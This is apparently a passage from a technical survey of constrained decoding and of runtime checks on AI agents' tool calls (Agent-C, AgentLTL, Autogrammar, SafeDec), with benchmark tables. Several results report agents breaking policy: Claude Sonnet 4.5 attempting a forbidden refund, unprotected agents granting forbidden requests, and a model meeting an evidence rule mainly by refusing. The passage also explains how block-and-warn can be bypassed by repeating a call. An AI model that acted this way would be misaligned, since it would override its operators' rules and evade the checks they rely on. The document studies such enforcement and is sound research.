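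Methods that train a neural classifier to estimate the completion probability lack this property, because a classifier can give a positive value to a prefix that can no longer satisfy the constraint. On CommonGen, the classifier-based method FUDGE included all the required words in only 47 per cent of its sentences, while GeLaTo and Ctrl-G included them in every sentence.

The method is incomplete if the HMM gives some permitted texts probability zero, and unfaithful if the HMM's completion probabilities contain any error. Suppose the language model in the example rarely leaves a case open, complying with probability 0.9 after o or n and always after c. Exact conditioning would then choose o, c and n with probabilities of 10, 22 and 68 per cent. Ctrl-G chooses c more than twice as often as exact conditioning would, because its HMM predicts that the agent will often leave cases open.

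Ctrl-G would be an ordinary mask if every positive completion probability were set to 1, and it would condition exactly if the HMM's completion probabilities equalled the language model's. An HMM that only approximates those probabilities does not always improve on the mask, as Dang and colleagues found in their SQL experiments with a single particle.

### Tests of Ctrl-G

For their largest test, Zhang and colleagues used TULU2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained an HMM with 32,768 hidden states, and about 2 billion parameters of its own, on 5 million texts from the model. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in it, with up to three given phrases and a prescribed range of lengths. Crowd workers rated the quality from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules. The table shows the cases with both kinds of rule, where "good" means a rating above 3:

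| | Continuation: obeyed | Continuation: obeyed and good | Gap: obeyed | Gap: obeyed and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2, instructions only | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 59% | 57% | 27% | 14% |
| TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 100% | 90% | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations on average (4.40 against 4.08), but Ctrl-G did better at filling gaps (3.67 against 3.44). Ctrl-G treats the text after the gap as part of the rule. TULU2 is given only the text before the gap, so the HMM alone has to steer it towards something that fits what follows.

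These ratings do not measure how faithful the samples are, because the program generated 128 texts for each test case and kept only the one to which the language model gave the highest probability. This selection helps a user who wants one good text, but it would distort the frequencies even if every completion probability were exact.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that could improve accuracy only indirectly. On 293 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, TULU2 failed to use all the numbers in the question. When they required every number to appear in the reasoning, all the solutions complied, but accuracy on those problems rose only from 24.9 to 28.3 per cent.

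### Rules that only an NFA can express compactly

Ctrl-G needs a DFA, even when an NFA would be exponentially smaller, because on an NFA its backward calculation would count a text once for every accepting path. Sun and Meel's NFA-LM avoids this overcounting by estimating the table from random samples, using a weighted version of the approximate counting method for NFAs.

For each pair of NFA state and hidden state, NFA-LM stores a random sample of accepted continuations and an estimate of the total probability of all accepted continuations under the HMM. It builds the samples backwards from the end of the text, removing duplicates as the counting method does. It also takes medians over independent repetitions to make a bad estimate less likely. During generation, the prefix may lead to several NFA states, so NFA-LM merges their samples and again counts each continuation once.

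Like Ctrl-G, NFA-LM satisfies the rule even when its estimates are poor. An estimate is above zero only if there is at least one stored continuation, and the NFA accepts every stored continuation.

Sun and Meel prove three theorems. They use a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, for a text of n tokens, an NFA with m states and an HMM with h hidden states:

- **Accuracy of the estimates.** For any given text that the HMM can produce, all the estimates along the text are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the HMM's exact completion probabilities, with probability at least 1 − δ.
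- **Accuracy of the output.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the total variation distance between the output of NFA-LM and that of exact HMM guidance is at most nε. This theorem assumes that some permitted token always has a positive weight.
- **Running time.** The time grows as V · n² · m³ · h² / ε² for a vocabulary of V tokens, apart from logarithmic factors in n, m, h and 1/δ.

They tested the system on 500 rules from the ten families for which DFAs are exponentially larger than NFAs. The NFAs had at most 50 states, the rules tracked up to 20 keywords, and the texts could be up to 64 tokens long. Each attempt had 256 seconds, and ε and δ were both 0.1. The results for the small open-weight model Gemma-4-E2B, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for comparison, were:

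| | Rules obeyed | Average time | Quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, instructions only | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Gemma, instructions only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma with XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma with Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma with NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

A second small model, Qwen3.5-2B, showed the same pattern. On its own it had a success rate of 38 per cent, and its quality scores were 1.75 with XGrammar, 2.58 with Ctrl-G and 2.44 with NFA-LM. Ctrl-G did not produce any texts that broke a rule, and failed only when a rule's DFA was too large for the time or memory available.

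One example shows why the texts from the masking engine XGrammar scored so badly. The sentence had to use words such as "hair", "iron" and "actress", and at least one keyword had to occur on both sides of the word "and". XGrammar wrote "The actress uses an iron to curl her hair for a dramatic effect", then repeated the word "end" 46 times and finished with "and uses" just before the length limit. The mask had no effect until the limit was close, and by then the sentence was over. NFA-LM worked the repeated keyword into the sentence, which finished "for her role and uses the style in the film". XGrammar's text scored 1.5 and NFA-LM's scored 3.0.

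The quality scores of NFA-LM and XGrammar can be compared fairly because both completed all 500 tasks. The other scores are harder to compare because they cover only the tasks that each method solved. Ctrl-G solved mostly the easier rules, which is a likelier reason for its higher score than the one Sun and Meel give, its exact completion probabilities. NFA-LM's estimates were within a third of a per cent of the exact values wherever they could check them, and an error that small would not noticeably lower quality. GPT-5.6 Luna was also the judge, so it rated its own texts.

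### Testing the error bound

The bound on the output is uninformative for this experiment because total variation distance never exceeds 1, and with n = 64 and ε = 0.1 the bound is nε = 6.4. A slightly tighter expression in the proof gives 5.9. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 would require ε to be about 0.0016, which would increase the running time in the third theorem by a factor of about 4,000.

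The measured errors are much smaller than the tolerance. Sun and Meel were able to compute the exact completion probabilities for Gemma's HMM by brute force for 232 of the 500 rules within the time limit. For these rules, the largest relative error at any prefix was 0.00315. Substituting this for ε gives a distance of about 0.2, so the probability of some set of outputs could still be wrong by about 20 percentage points.

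The true distance is probably smaller, because few prefixes would have the largest error. But 0.2 is not a guaranteed bound, because it was calculated from the prefixes of particular texts rather than all texts, and the 268 rules that the brute-force calculation could not handle may have larger errors.

Both figures also measure the distance to exact HMM guidance, which is what Ctrl-G would produce with unlimited time. Sun and Meel acknowledge that they do not cover the difference between the HMM and the language model. In the worked example with the forgetful HMM, the table B was exact, so the error as these theorems define it was zero, yet the program still chose c more than twice as often as it should have. The corrected samplers can reduce the remaining error by reweighting several traces, but their running time is no longer fixed.

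### How much an HMM can remember

The gap is likely to be large when the completion probability depends on details of the prefix. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that, under an HMM with h hidden states, the beginning of a text and the rest can share at most log₂ h bits of information, because the beginning can influence the prediction of the rest only through the hidden state. The limit is 15 bits for Ctrl-G's 32,768 hidden states and 7 bits for NFA-LM's 128. Increasing NFA-LM's HMM to the size of Ctrl-G's would multiply the running time in the third theorem by about 65,000.

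In the model from the hardness proof, whether the text ends on time depends on m random bits and an arbitrary formula, so an HMM may need up to about 2ᵐ hidden states to reproduce the completion probabilities. Ordinary text needs far less memory, but Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that HMMs often make poor use of the memory they have. For example, words such as "season" and "game" are more likely after "they fired the coach after just one" than after the same sentence about an employee, but a standard HMM trained on GPT-2 large gave almost the same predictions for both.

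Learning to Look Ahead still uses the HMM to model future tokens, but uses the language model to summarise the prefix. A small added layer takes the language model's internal representation of the prefix and predicts the probability of each hidden state. The HMM then starts from these probabilities and uses the same backward table as in Ctrl-G.

This is fast for two reasons. The program runs the language model only once per step, rather than once for every token in the vocabulary, because it uses a single HMM update to account for each candidate token. The HMM's probabilities also stay the same for every prefix, so the program does not have to recompute the whole table at every step, as it would if the added layer predicted a new HMM each time.

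The new method reduced perplexity on continuations by roughly 10 to 15 per cent compared with standard HMMs of the same size. The improvement was largest for the next few tokens and faded with distance, so it probably helps least with obligations that have distant deadlines. The limit of log₂ h bits still applies, although the added layer uses those bits better.

On CommonGen, the method again included every required word and scored 32.1 BLEU-4, compared with 29.0 for a standard HMM. This gap may overstate the effect of the added layer, because Zhang and colleagues reported the 29.0 for GeLaTo, and Ctrl-G had already reached 31.5 with a larger standard HMM.

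The same calculation works for some properties that have no yes-or-no definition. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the DFA with a small classifier that gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights over the whole text. The HMM can compute the expected value of this product exactly. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the classifier bans certain tokens outright. With weights in between, it expresses a preference, such as for non-toxic text, but does not guarantee that any single output will satisfy it.

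Yidou-Weng and colleagues used such a classifier with GPT-2 large and reduced the average toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.015, taking 14 per cent more time. A standard HMM had already reduced the score to 0.016, so the better summary of the past made hardly any difference, perhaps because the classifier looks only at individual words.

### Rules that need a stack

Rules with unlimited nesting need a pushdown automaton instead of a DFA. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) extends the HMM method to deterministic pushdown automata.

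A table with an entry for every possible stack would be far too large. With two kinds of bracket, 20 open brackets can form about a million different stacks. Scribner and colleagues avoid this because an automaton can remove stack symbols only from the top. To empty a stack with the symbol v on top of a remainder W, it must first remove v and everything added above W, and only then can it start on W. If k tokens remain, the probability of emptying the whole stack is therefore

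P(vW empty after k tokens) = Σ P(v empty after u tokens) · P(W empty after k − u tokens)

The sum covers every u from 0 to k. In the full version, the program also sums over the automaton state and the hidden state when v is gone. It needs table entries only for single stack symbols, which it combines to get the value for any stack. Building and using the table both take polynomial time.

The tests so far are very small. Scribner and colleagues checked the method against brute-force calculations for balanced brackets, using random HMMs with two hidden states and sequences of up to ten tokens. The results agreed in every case. They did not connect the method to a language model, which would also require handling tokens that cross the boundaries between the grammar's symbols.

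In their speed test, Ctrl-G's time and memory grew exponentially with sequence length, while the new method's memory grew linearly and its time quadratically. This comparison is unfair to Ctrl-G, because the test used only one kind of bracket and gave Ctrl-G a separate DFA state for every possible content of the stack. A DFA for one kind of bracket only has to count the open ones, and about 33 states are enough for sequences of 64 tokens. Counting is also enough for a rule that each opened case needs its own close, as long as the session has a length limit. A stack is necessary when there are several kinds of bracket, or several kinds of task that the agent must finish in reverse order.

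The new method also scales worse with the size of the HMM. Its table has entries for every pair of hidden states, because it must record the HMM's state before and after each stack symbol disappears. With 32,768 hidden states and 64 tokens, even an automaton with one state and one stack symbol would need about 69 billion entries. With 128 hidden states, it would need about a million.

### Diffusion language models

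A diffusion language model does not need a separate HMM, because its independent predictions at each step already form a simple distribution. The model starts with every position blank. At each step, the program draws a complete text from the predictions, keeps some of the tokens, usually those with the highest confidence, and blanks the rest for the next step.

An ordinary mask does not work here. If the output must be a two-character number, both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the mask has to allow a decimal point in either position. Drawing each position independently can then produce "..", which is invalid. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* solves this with a backward calculation over the automaton's states, similar to the one in Ctrl-G but without hidden states. Every text drawn this way, including the final one, obeys the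 rule.

Each draw is exact for the current predictions, but the sequence of steps as a whole is not. The program chooses which tokens to keep by weighting the possible continuations with the current predictions, which change once those tokens are added to the model's input. Like the HMM in Ctrl-G, the independent predictions affect how faithful the output is, but not whether it obeys the rule.

The calculation normally processes positions one at a time, which is slow on graphics processors. A faster version first samples the automaton's state at the midpoint of the text. Given that state, the two halves are independent, so the program can split both again in parallel. A text of 256 tokens needs about 8 rounds. In a test on function calls, the sequential version increased running time by 114 per cent and the faster one by 4 per cent.

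The gain in accuracy depended on what the rule contained. These are the results for the model Dream-7B when it always took the most probable tokens:

| Task | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls in Python format | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 53.6% | 100% |
| Database queries in SQL | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics with symbols | 39.9% | 40.2% |

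The arithmetic score was perfect because the rule required every calculation to be correct and the last result to equal the target, so the automaton accepted only solutions. The Sudoku rule was much weaker. It enforced the shape of the grid and the given digits, but not the constraints on rows, columns and boxes, which the model had to satisfy without help. For SQL and mathematics, the rule fixed only the form of the answer, and most of the important errors were in the content.

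Part of the improvement in function calls came from the order in which the program fixed the tokens. When it ordered them by the model's original confidence, accuracy on the Python calls was 61.5 per cent. Recalculating the confidence under the rule raised this to 69.7 per cent, close to the 70.8 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B, an autoregressive model of similar size, but below the 80.1 per cent of Qwen3-8B.

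Because the SQL rule needed an NFA (with about 10,000 states), the method weights each query by its number of accepting paths. This makes it inexact even within a single step. Sun and Meel's way of counting each text only once could in principle correct the weights, but the program would have to repeat the estimates at every step because the predictions change.

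## Enforcing rules on the actions of agents

A program that controls a language model's text can choose each token so that the finished text obeys a rule. Rules for agents are mostly about events outside the text, such as reading a customer's record or paying a refund. Each of these events starts as a tool call and happens only if the runtime program passes the call on. A developer can therefore enforce rules in the runtime program, even for models whose token probabilities are secret.

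### The tool call as the unit of enforcement

Rules A and B apply to whole actions, and a single token rarely identifies an action, as we saw with the tool names read_record and read_policy. The arguments matter too, because whether an agent may pay a refund depends on the order and the payment method, which the model writes after the tool's name.

Before the runtime executes a call, a program can discard it and ask the model for another, which takes only some extra computation. Once a payment call has executed, the money has left the account. Checking calls also leaves the model free to reason in ordinary text between them, which avoids most of the quality problems that masks can cause. The traces are also short, since a session of several thousand tokens may contain only ten calls.

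The main weakness is that the rules cover tool calls but not messages to the customer. An agent that has properly authenticated a customer and read the record can still reveal too much of it in its next reply. A developer could treat each reply as an action with its own rule, but a program would then have to decide whether free text discloses private information.

A check can run at three times. During generation, a program can stop a bad call early and save tokens, but it needs control over how the model samples them. Before execution, the runtime has the complete call and can look up facts in a database, and this works with any model. After the run, a program can use the whole trace to check whether obligations such as Rule B were met, but it can no longer prevent anything. These later checks are useful for testing, audits and training.

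Most of the recent research systems check calls before they run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) lists several that differ mainly in how they state the rules. One translates written policies into formulas for a solver, and another, PCAS, queries a record of what several cooperating agents have done. A third, Reinforced Agent, has a second language model review each call, and that model can also make mistakes.

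### Agent-C: temporal rules with data

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which can check calls either as the model generates them or just before execution. Each event in its trace records the tool, its arguments, selected facts from the tools' databases just before the call, and the tool's output. Developers write rules with five predicates:

- **Before(P, Q):** every call of P has an earlier call of Q.
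- **After(P, Q):** every call of P has a later call of Q.
- **Seq(P, Q):** a call of P happens, and a call of Q happens later.
- **Forall(P):** every call of P meets a given condition on its arguments.
- **Exists(P):** at least one call of P meets such a condition.

The first three can also include conditions on the data. The predicates can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", but the language has no "next" operator. Rule A becomes Before(read, authenticate), and Rule B becomes After(open, close). Seq(authenticate, read) would mistranslate Rule A, because it requires a read to happen and does not forbid a read before authentication.

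The conditions on data fix the two weaknesses of Rules A and B mentioned earlier. Agent-C's retail rule keeps one customer's authentication from covering another customer's record by requiring an earlier, successful search for the user by email that returned the owner of the requested order. An After rule can require the case numbers to match, so that each case needs its own close. No finite automaton can enforce this requirement for an unlimited number of cases.

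Some facts never appear in the trace, such as how a customer paid for an order last month. Tool developers supply small read-only functions that look them up. In one test, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and referred the case to a human.

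This check is reliable only if the facts do not change before the tool runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process modifies the data. In a real shop, a warehouse could ship a pending order just after the check, so the developer would have to put the check and the action in a single database transaction.

### Does some compliant continuation exist?

Agent-C does not build an automaton. It translates the rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about "every" and "some" position in a trace. The two rules become:

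Rule A: for every position t with a read, there is a position t′ < t with an authentication.

Rule B: for every position t with an open, there is a position t′ > t with a close.

The program then adds formulas that fix the events so far and the proposed call, and leaves all later positions undetermined. Two more formulas require the trace to end at some point, with no calls after the end. Z3, a solver for formulas about numbers, text and other data, searches for later events that satisfy all the formulas at once. If it finds some, at least one continuation complies and the call may go ahead. This applies the viable-prefix test from masked decoding to calls.

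Suppose the agent has answered a general question and now proposes a read. The only earlier position contains the general question, so nothing the solver adds later can satisfy Rule A. Agent-C therefore rejects the call. If the agent proposes to open a case instead, the solver can put a close at the next position and the end after it, so Agent-C allows the call.

Kamath and colleagues considered a stricter test that would require every continuation to comply. It would reject almost everything, because an agent that has followed the rules so far could still break one later.

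A solver can take a very long time to answer questions in first-order logic, and no general method can answer all of them. Agent-C limits the solver to two minutes per question. Its algorithm allows a call only after a positive answer, so a timeout blocks the call. This is sound, but it can block calls that the rules permit.

### Backtracking and re-prompting

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls the generation itself. It has the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time, and checks that each argument has the right type. Once the call has all its arguments, Agent-C runs the solver. If the solver finds a violation, Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the tool's name and generates again, with a penalty on the choices that led to the violation. Without the penalty, the model would write the same call again, because the tests always used the open models' most probable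 tokens.

Because commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities of all tokens, Agent-C waits for their models to complete a call, then checks it and, if necessary, prompts the model again. If all attempts up to a fixed limit fail, both versions of Agent-C record an error message that the model receives at its next step.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two versions on the small open model Qwen3-8B, using the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a policy, and the token counts are averages per request to the model:

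| | Retail: backtracking | Retail: re-prompting | Airline: backtracking | Airline: re-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Both versions enforced the rules fully, so access to the probabilities affected only the cost and the number of completed tasks.

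### What Agent-C's theorems cover

Kamath and colleagues call a trace compliant if at least one continuation satisfies the rules. They prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call that Agent-C allows. If the program evaluates the atoms correctly, this is enough to enforce Rule A, because a trace without an early read will still have none however the session ends.

Obligations are harder because the solver's question assumes a cooperative future. The solver can fill in later tool outputs with whatever values satisfy the rules, and it has no model of what the tools or customers will really do. Suppose an agent works under three rules:

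1. Every case it opens needs a later close.
2. A close needs an earlier successful authentication.
3. The agent may try to authenticate only once.

Agent-C allows the agent to open a case before authenticating, because authentication could succeed and the agent could then close the case. If the agent does this and authentication fails, no compliant continuation remains. The solver then rejects every further call, including harmless ones, and the session cannot end properly. Under a winning strategy, in the sense of the games described earlier, the agent would authenticate before opening the case.

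This example also contradicts a step in the detailed proof, which assumes that recording a tool's output never makes a compliant trace non-compliant. The main theorem about complete runs does not depend on that step. It covers runs that end in the state End_safe, which Agent-C enters only after the solver confirms that the finished trace satisfies the rules.

Runs can also end in a state called End_error, which the theorem does not cover. When the model writes a final text instead of a tool call, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the session may end there. If a case is still open, Agent-C ends the session in End_error rather than forcing the agent to close the case. Agent-C therefore detects violations of Rule B but does not prevent them.

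If c stands for a successful close, even End_safe guarantees less than Rule B. An After rule can refer to the later call's arguments but not its output, so calling the close tool satisfies the rule even if the tool fails.

### Results on τ-bench

The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added to each setting 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. They compared Agent-C with two other safeguards, AgentSpec and DynaGuard. AgentSpec uses formal rules with triggers and conditions but cannot look up facts in the tools' databases. DynaGuard, the safeguard from the Sofia Li example, uses a second language model as a judge.

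In the table, conformance and utility come from the ordinary tasks, and harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which the customer succeeded:

| Model and safeguard | Retail: conformance | Retail: utility | Retail: harm | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility | Airline: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% | 100% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 0% |
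| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% | 100% | 43.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 42.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% | 71.3% | 38.0% | 2.0% |

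The perfect conformance shows only that Agent-C works as designed, because it enforces the same policies that the test scores. The zero for harm adds little. Kamath and colleagues listed the malicious calls for each task by hand, which makes the measure partly independent of the rules, but they count a run as harmful only if it also broke a policy, so a system with full conformance gets zero automatically. The harm figures are more useful for the unprotected agents. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93 per cent of the ordinary retail tasks but gave the customer what the policy forbids in 5 of the 17 adversarial ones.

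Utility, the best evidence that enforcement did not simply stop the agents from working, more than doubled for Qwen3-32B in both settings. Part of the gain comes from how utility is defined, since an unprotected agent gets no credit for a task it completes while breaking a policy. In one retail task, Qwen3-8B first tried to look up an order without authenticating the customer. Agent-C rejected the call, and the model then authenticated the customer by name and zip code and finished the task.

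The two commercial models gained between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points. The smallest gain, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, was less than one task out of 50. Kamath and colleagues report in the ICLR 2026 version that utility across all ordinary tasks rose from 66.1 to 69.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent for GPT-5. The overall conformance rates without a safeguard, 77.4 and 83.7 per cent, include the adversarial tasks. On ordinary tasks alone, both models conformed in about 86 per cent of runs.

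AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C in one of the six comparisons, the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, by between one and two tasks out of 50. AgentSpec's results also depend on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into its language. In one failure, caused by the missing database lookups, AgentSpec confirmed who the customer was but then let the agent open another customer's order.

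In retail, DynaGuard lowered utility for all three Qwen3 models, and with Qwen3-32B it also increased harm. Its judge rejected many calls in some conversations and still missed violations. In one airline task, it let the agent cancel another customer's reservation without authentication.

With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, 44 per cent more than the unprotected agent and slightly less than DynaGuard. The overhead was larger with the smaller models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. With each of them, Agent-C took more than twice as long as the unprotected agent on the retail tasks.

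Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 with much stronger models, so the figures for unprotected agents are out of date. The theorems do not depend on the model. But the retail rules shown in the paper all use Before, so the perfect scores provide little evidence about obligations.

### Blocking a call and warning about it

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, uses one set of rules for scoring finished runs, checking calls before execution, and training. Its language combines the usual temporal operators with statements about all or some of the values in a trace. For example, a rule can require the agent to eventually write back every file it has read.

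Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a trace is the weighted share of rules it satisfies:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

The rules cover which tools are called, in what order, how many times and with what arguments. Rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73 per cent of the weight, so that one early arithmetic error does not ruin the score by making many later arguments wrong.

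Before each call runs, the program adds the call to the trace and checks, for each rule, whether some continuation could still satisfy it. "Eventually" rules always pass this check while the session is running, so the program leaves them for the final score.

Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to a violation. In "soft-block", the program refuses the call and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. In "block-and-warn", the program refuses the call and sends a warning, but if the model's next call is identical, the program treats it as deliberate and executes it. An agent could therefore break Rule A by making the same call twice in a row, so block-and-warn is not a sound enforcement method, though it does test whether a model corrects its mistakes when it learns of them.

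The test tasks are small procedures with arithmetic tools whose names reveal nothing. In one, the agent calls a tool with 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds each even result and twice each odd result to a total, and stops when the total reaches 10. The first two results are 2 and 5, so the correct answer is 12 after two calls. Longer tasks need up to 50 calls. These are the average compliance scores:

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
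|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved the scores of five of the seven models and slightly lowered those of the other two, which had done well without it. Soft-block, the stricter method, lowered three scores because the score also rewards progress. When the program ends a run early, it prevents further forbidden calls but also many of the required ones.

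No model reached a score of 1 with either method. Models rarely repeated a blocked call, so deliberate overrides explain little of the shortfall under block-and-warn. Much of it probably comes from agents never making required calls, and a program that can only refuse calls cannot fix that.

A high compliance score also does not guarantee correct answers. Without enforcement, Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance but answered only 43 per cent of tasks correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94 per cent correctly, but it often took steps in the wrong order and had a compliance score of 0.735.

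The compliance score can also be used as a training reward, since it gives partial credit. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer, and a quarter from similarity to a model solution. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and accuracy from 13.4 to 57.2 per cent. The average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of task left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent.

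The model therefore learned more than a few fixed sequences, though the compliance reward may not be the only cause, because the other two parts of the reward also favoured correct work. As with the semantic loss, training made violations rarer but did not rule them out. Accuracy on the hardest kind of task, with nested loops and branches, was still zero.

Scoring a finished run against rules can reveal shortcuts that don't show in the final answer. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where certain functions were defined in public software projects. One rule required every name and file path in the answer to appear in some tool's output. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half the runs, but none of these answers satisfied the rule, which suggests that the model answered from memory. With stricter instructions to use only retrieved evidence, it satisfied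 the rule more often, but mainly by refusing to answer, since a refusal contains no names or file paths to check.

### Agents as state machines

A developer can also restrict an agent from the start by giving it a short list of possible actions and rules about their order. Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Autogrammar this way at Amazon Web Services, and describe it in *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*. The agent's task is to work out the grammar of a query language from examples and documentation, so that another model can write valid queries.

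Autogrammar is a state machine whose state holds the example queries and the candidate grammars. At each step, a language model chooses one of a few actions, such as proposing a grammar, testing one or returning the final result. LTL formulas limit the choices further. One forbids testing the same grammar twice unless the examples have changed in between. If the model makes a forbidden choice, the program rejects it and asks again.

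Autogrammar's most important guarantee is that it never trains on the data reserved for the final test. Enforcing this takes no temporal logic, because none of Autogrammar's actions can read that data. The simplest way to enforce a rule is to remove the tool that would let the agent break it, if the agent can do its work without that tool.

Another rule limits the running time. No program can guarantee a deadline in real time, so Cheang and colleagues require only that the agent's first choice of action after 120 minutes be to return a result. This rule is enforceable because it restricts only the agent's next choice, but an action started before the deadline can still run past it.

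Autogrammar ran 3.8 times as fast with the rules about time and repetition. The time limit alone could account for this gain, since runs on Amazon's log query language averaged 461 minutes without the rules, or 3.8 times the limit. The learned grammars were still about as precise, meaning that nearly all the queries they rejected were invalid. But for Amazon's language, the agent met the time limit by returning a less complete grammar, which caught only 17.6 per cent of invalid queries, down from 55.5 per cent.

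Cheang and colleagues then used a learned grammar as a check before execution. A program had a model write a log query, tested the query against the grammar, and asked the model again if the query failed, up to five attempts in all. Across six models, this significantly increased the share of queries that ran without an error on eight of ten tasks. The check is sound only if the program refuses to run the query when the last attempt also fails.

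### Robots and the need for a model of the world

The runtime can see exactly what an agent is about to request by reading its tool call. But a robot command such as "move forward" may or may not take the robot into a forbidden area, depending on its position and surroundings. The program therefore needs a dynamics model, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and the chosen action.

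*SafeDec*, presented at ICML 2026, applies masked decoding to robot navigation models that choose one action at a time. Its rules are written in signal temporal logic (STL). STL resembles LTL, but its atoms are inequalities between measured quantities and its operators have time intervals. For example, the formula G[0,10](distance > 0.5) requires the robot to stay more than half a metre from an obstacle for the next ten seconds.

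STL also defines robustness, which measures by how much a trace satisfies or breaks a rule. If the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle is 0.7 metres, the robustness of the example formula is 0.2. If it comes within 0.4 metres, the robustness is −0.1. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, as in Gödel's fuzzy logic.

An earlier version of the paper, *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025), describes two methods. The hard method predicts the next state for every possible action and gives probability zero to any action that would break the rule. The soft method computes the robustness ρ of each predicted state and adds β · exp(α · ρ) to the action's logit, so safer actions become more probable but none becomes impossible.

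Suppose two actions have equal logits but robustness values of 0.5 and −0.5. With α = 1 and β = 5, the soft method chooses the unsafe action with probability 0.5 per cent. Over 100 such independent choices, the robot would make at least one unsafe move in about 42 per cent of runs.

The tests used a navigation model called SPOC in simulated homes, with 200 runs for each setting. One rule told the robot to avoid certain zones, and the other told it to stay inside an area. A third method, common in robotics, replaced every unsafe action with a turn on the spot:

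| | Avoid zones: obeyed | Avoid zones: task done | Stay inside: obeyed | Stay inside: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 72.0% | 82.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Turn on the spot | 97.0% | 72.0% | 100% | 72.0% |
| Hard method | 97.0% | 72.5% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Soft method | 93.0% | 76.0% | 95.4% | 80.2% |

The hard method broke the first rule in 3 per cent of runs, despite a theorem that its trajectories satisfy the rule. The theorem covers the trajectory that the dynamics model predicts, so it applies to the real trajectory only if the predictions are exact. *SafeDec* therefore claims provable satisfaction only "under assumed dynamics". According to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), such guarantees also depend on how the developer encoded the constraint.

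Looking only one step ahead can also cause failures, because a robot may reach a permitted position from which every available action leads into a forbidden zone. The proof does not cover this case. Shielding handles it by computing in advance which states are safe to enter. An inaccurate prediction or such a dead end could explain the remaining 3 per cent.

*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* names exact conditioning as its ideal, but its hard method is a mask and can therefore distort the relative probabilities of the permitted routes.

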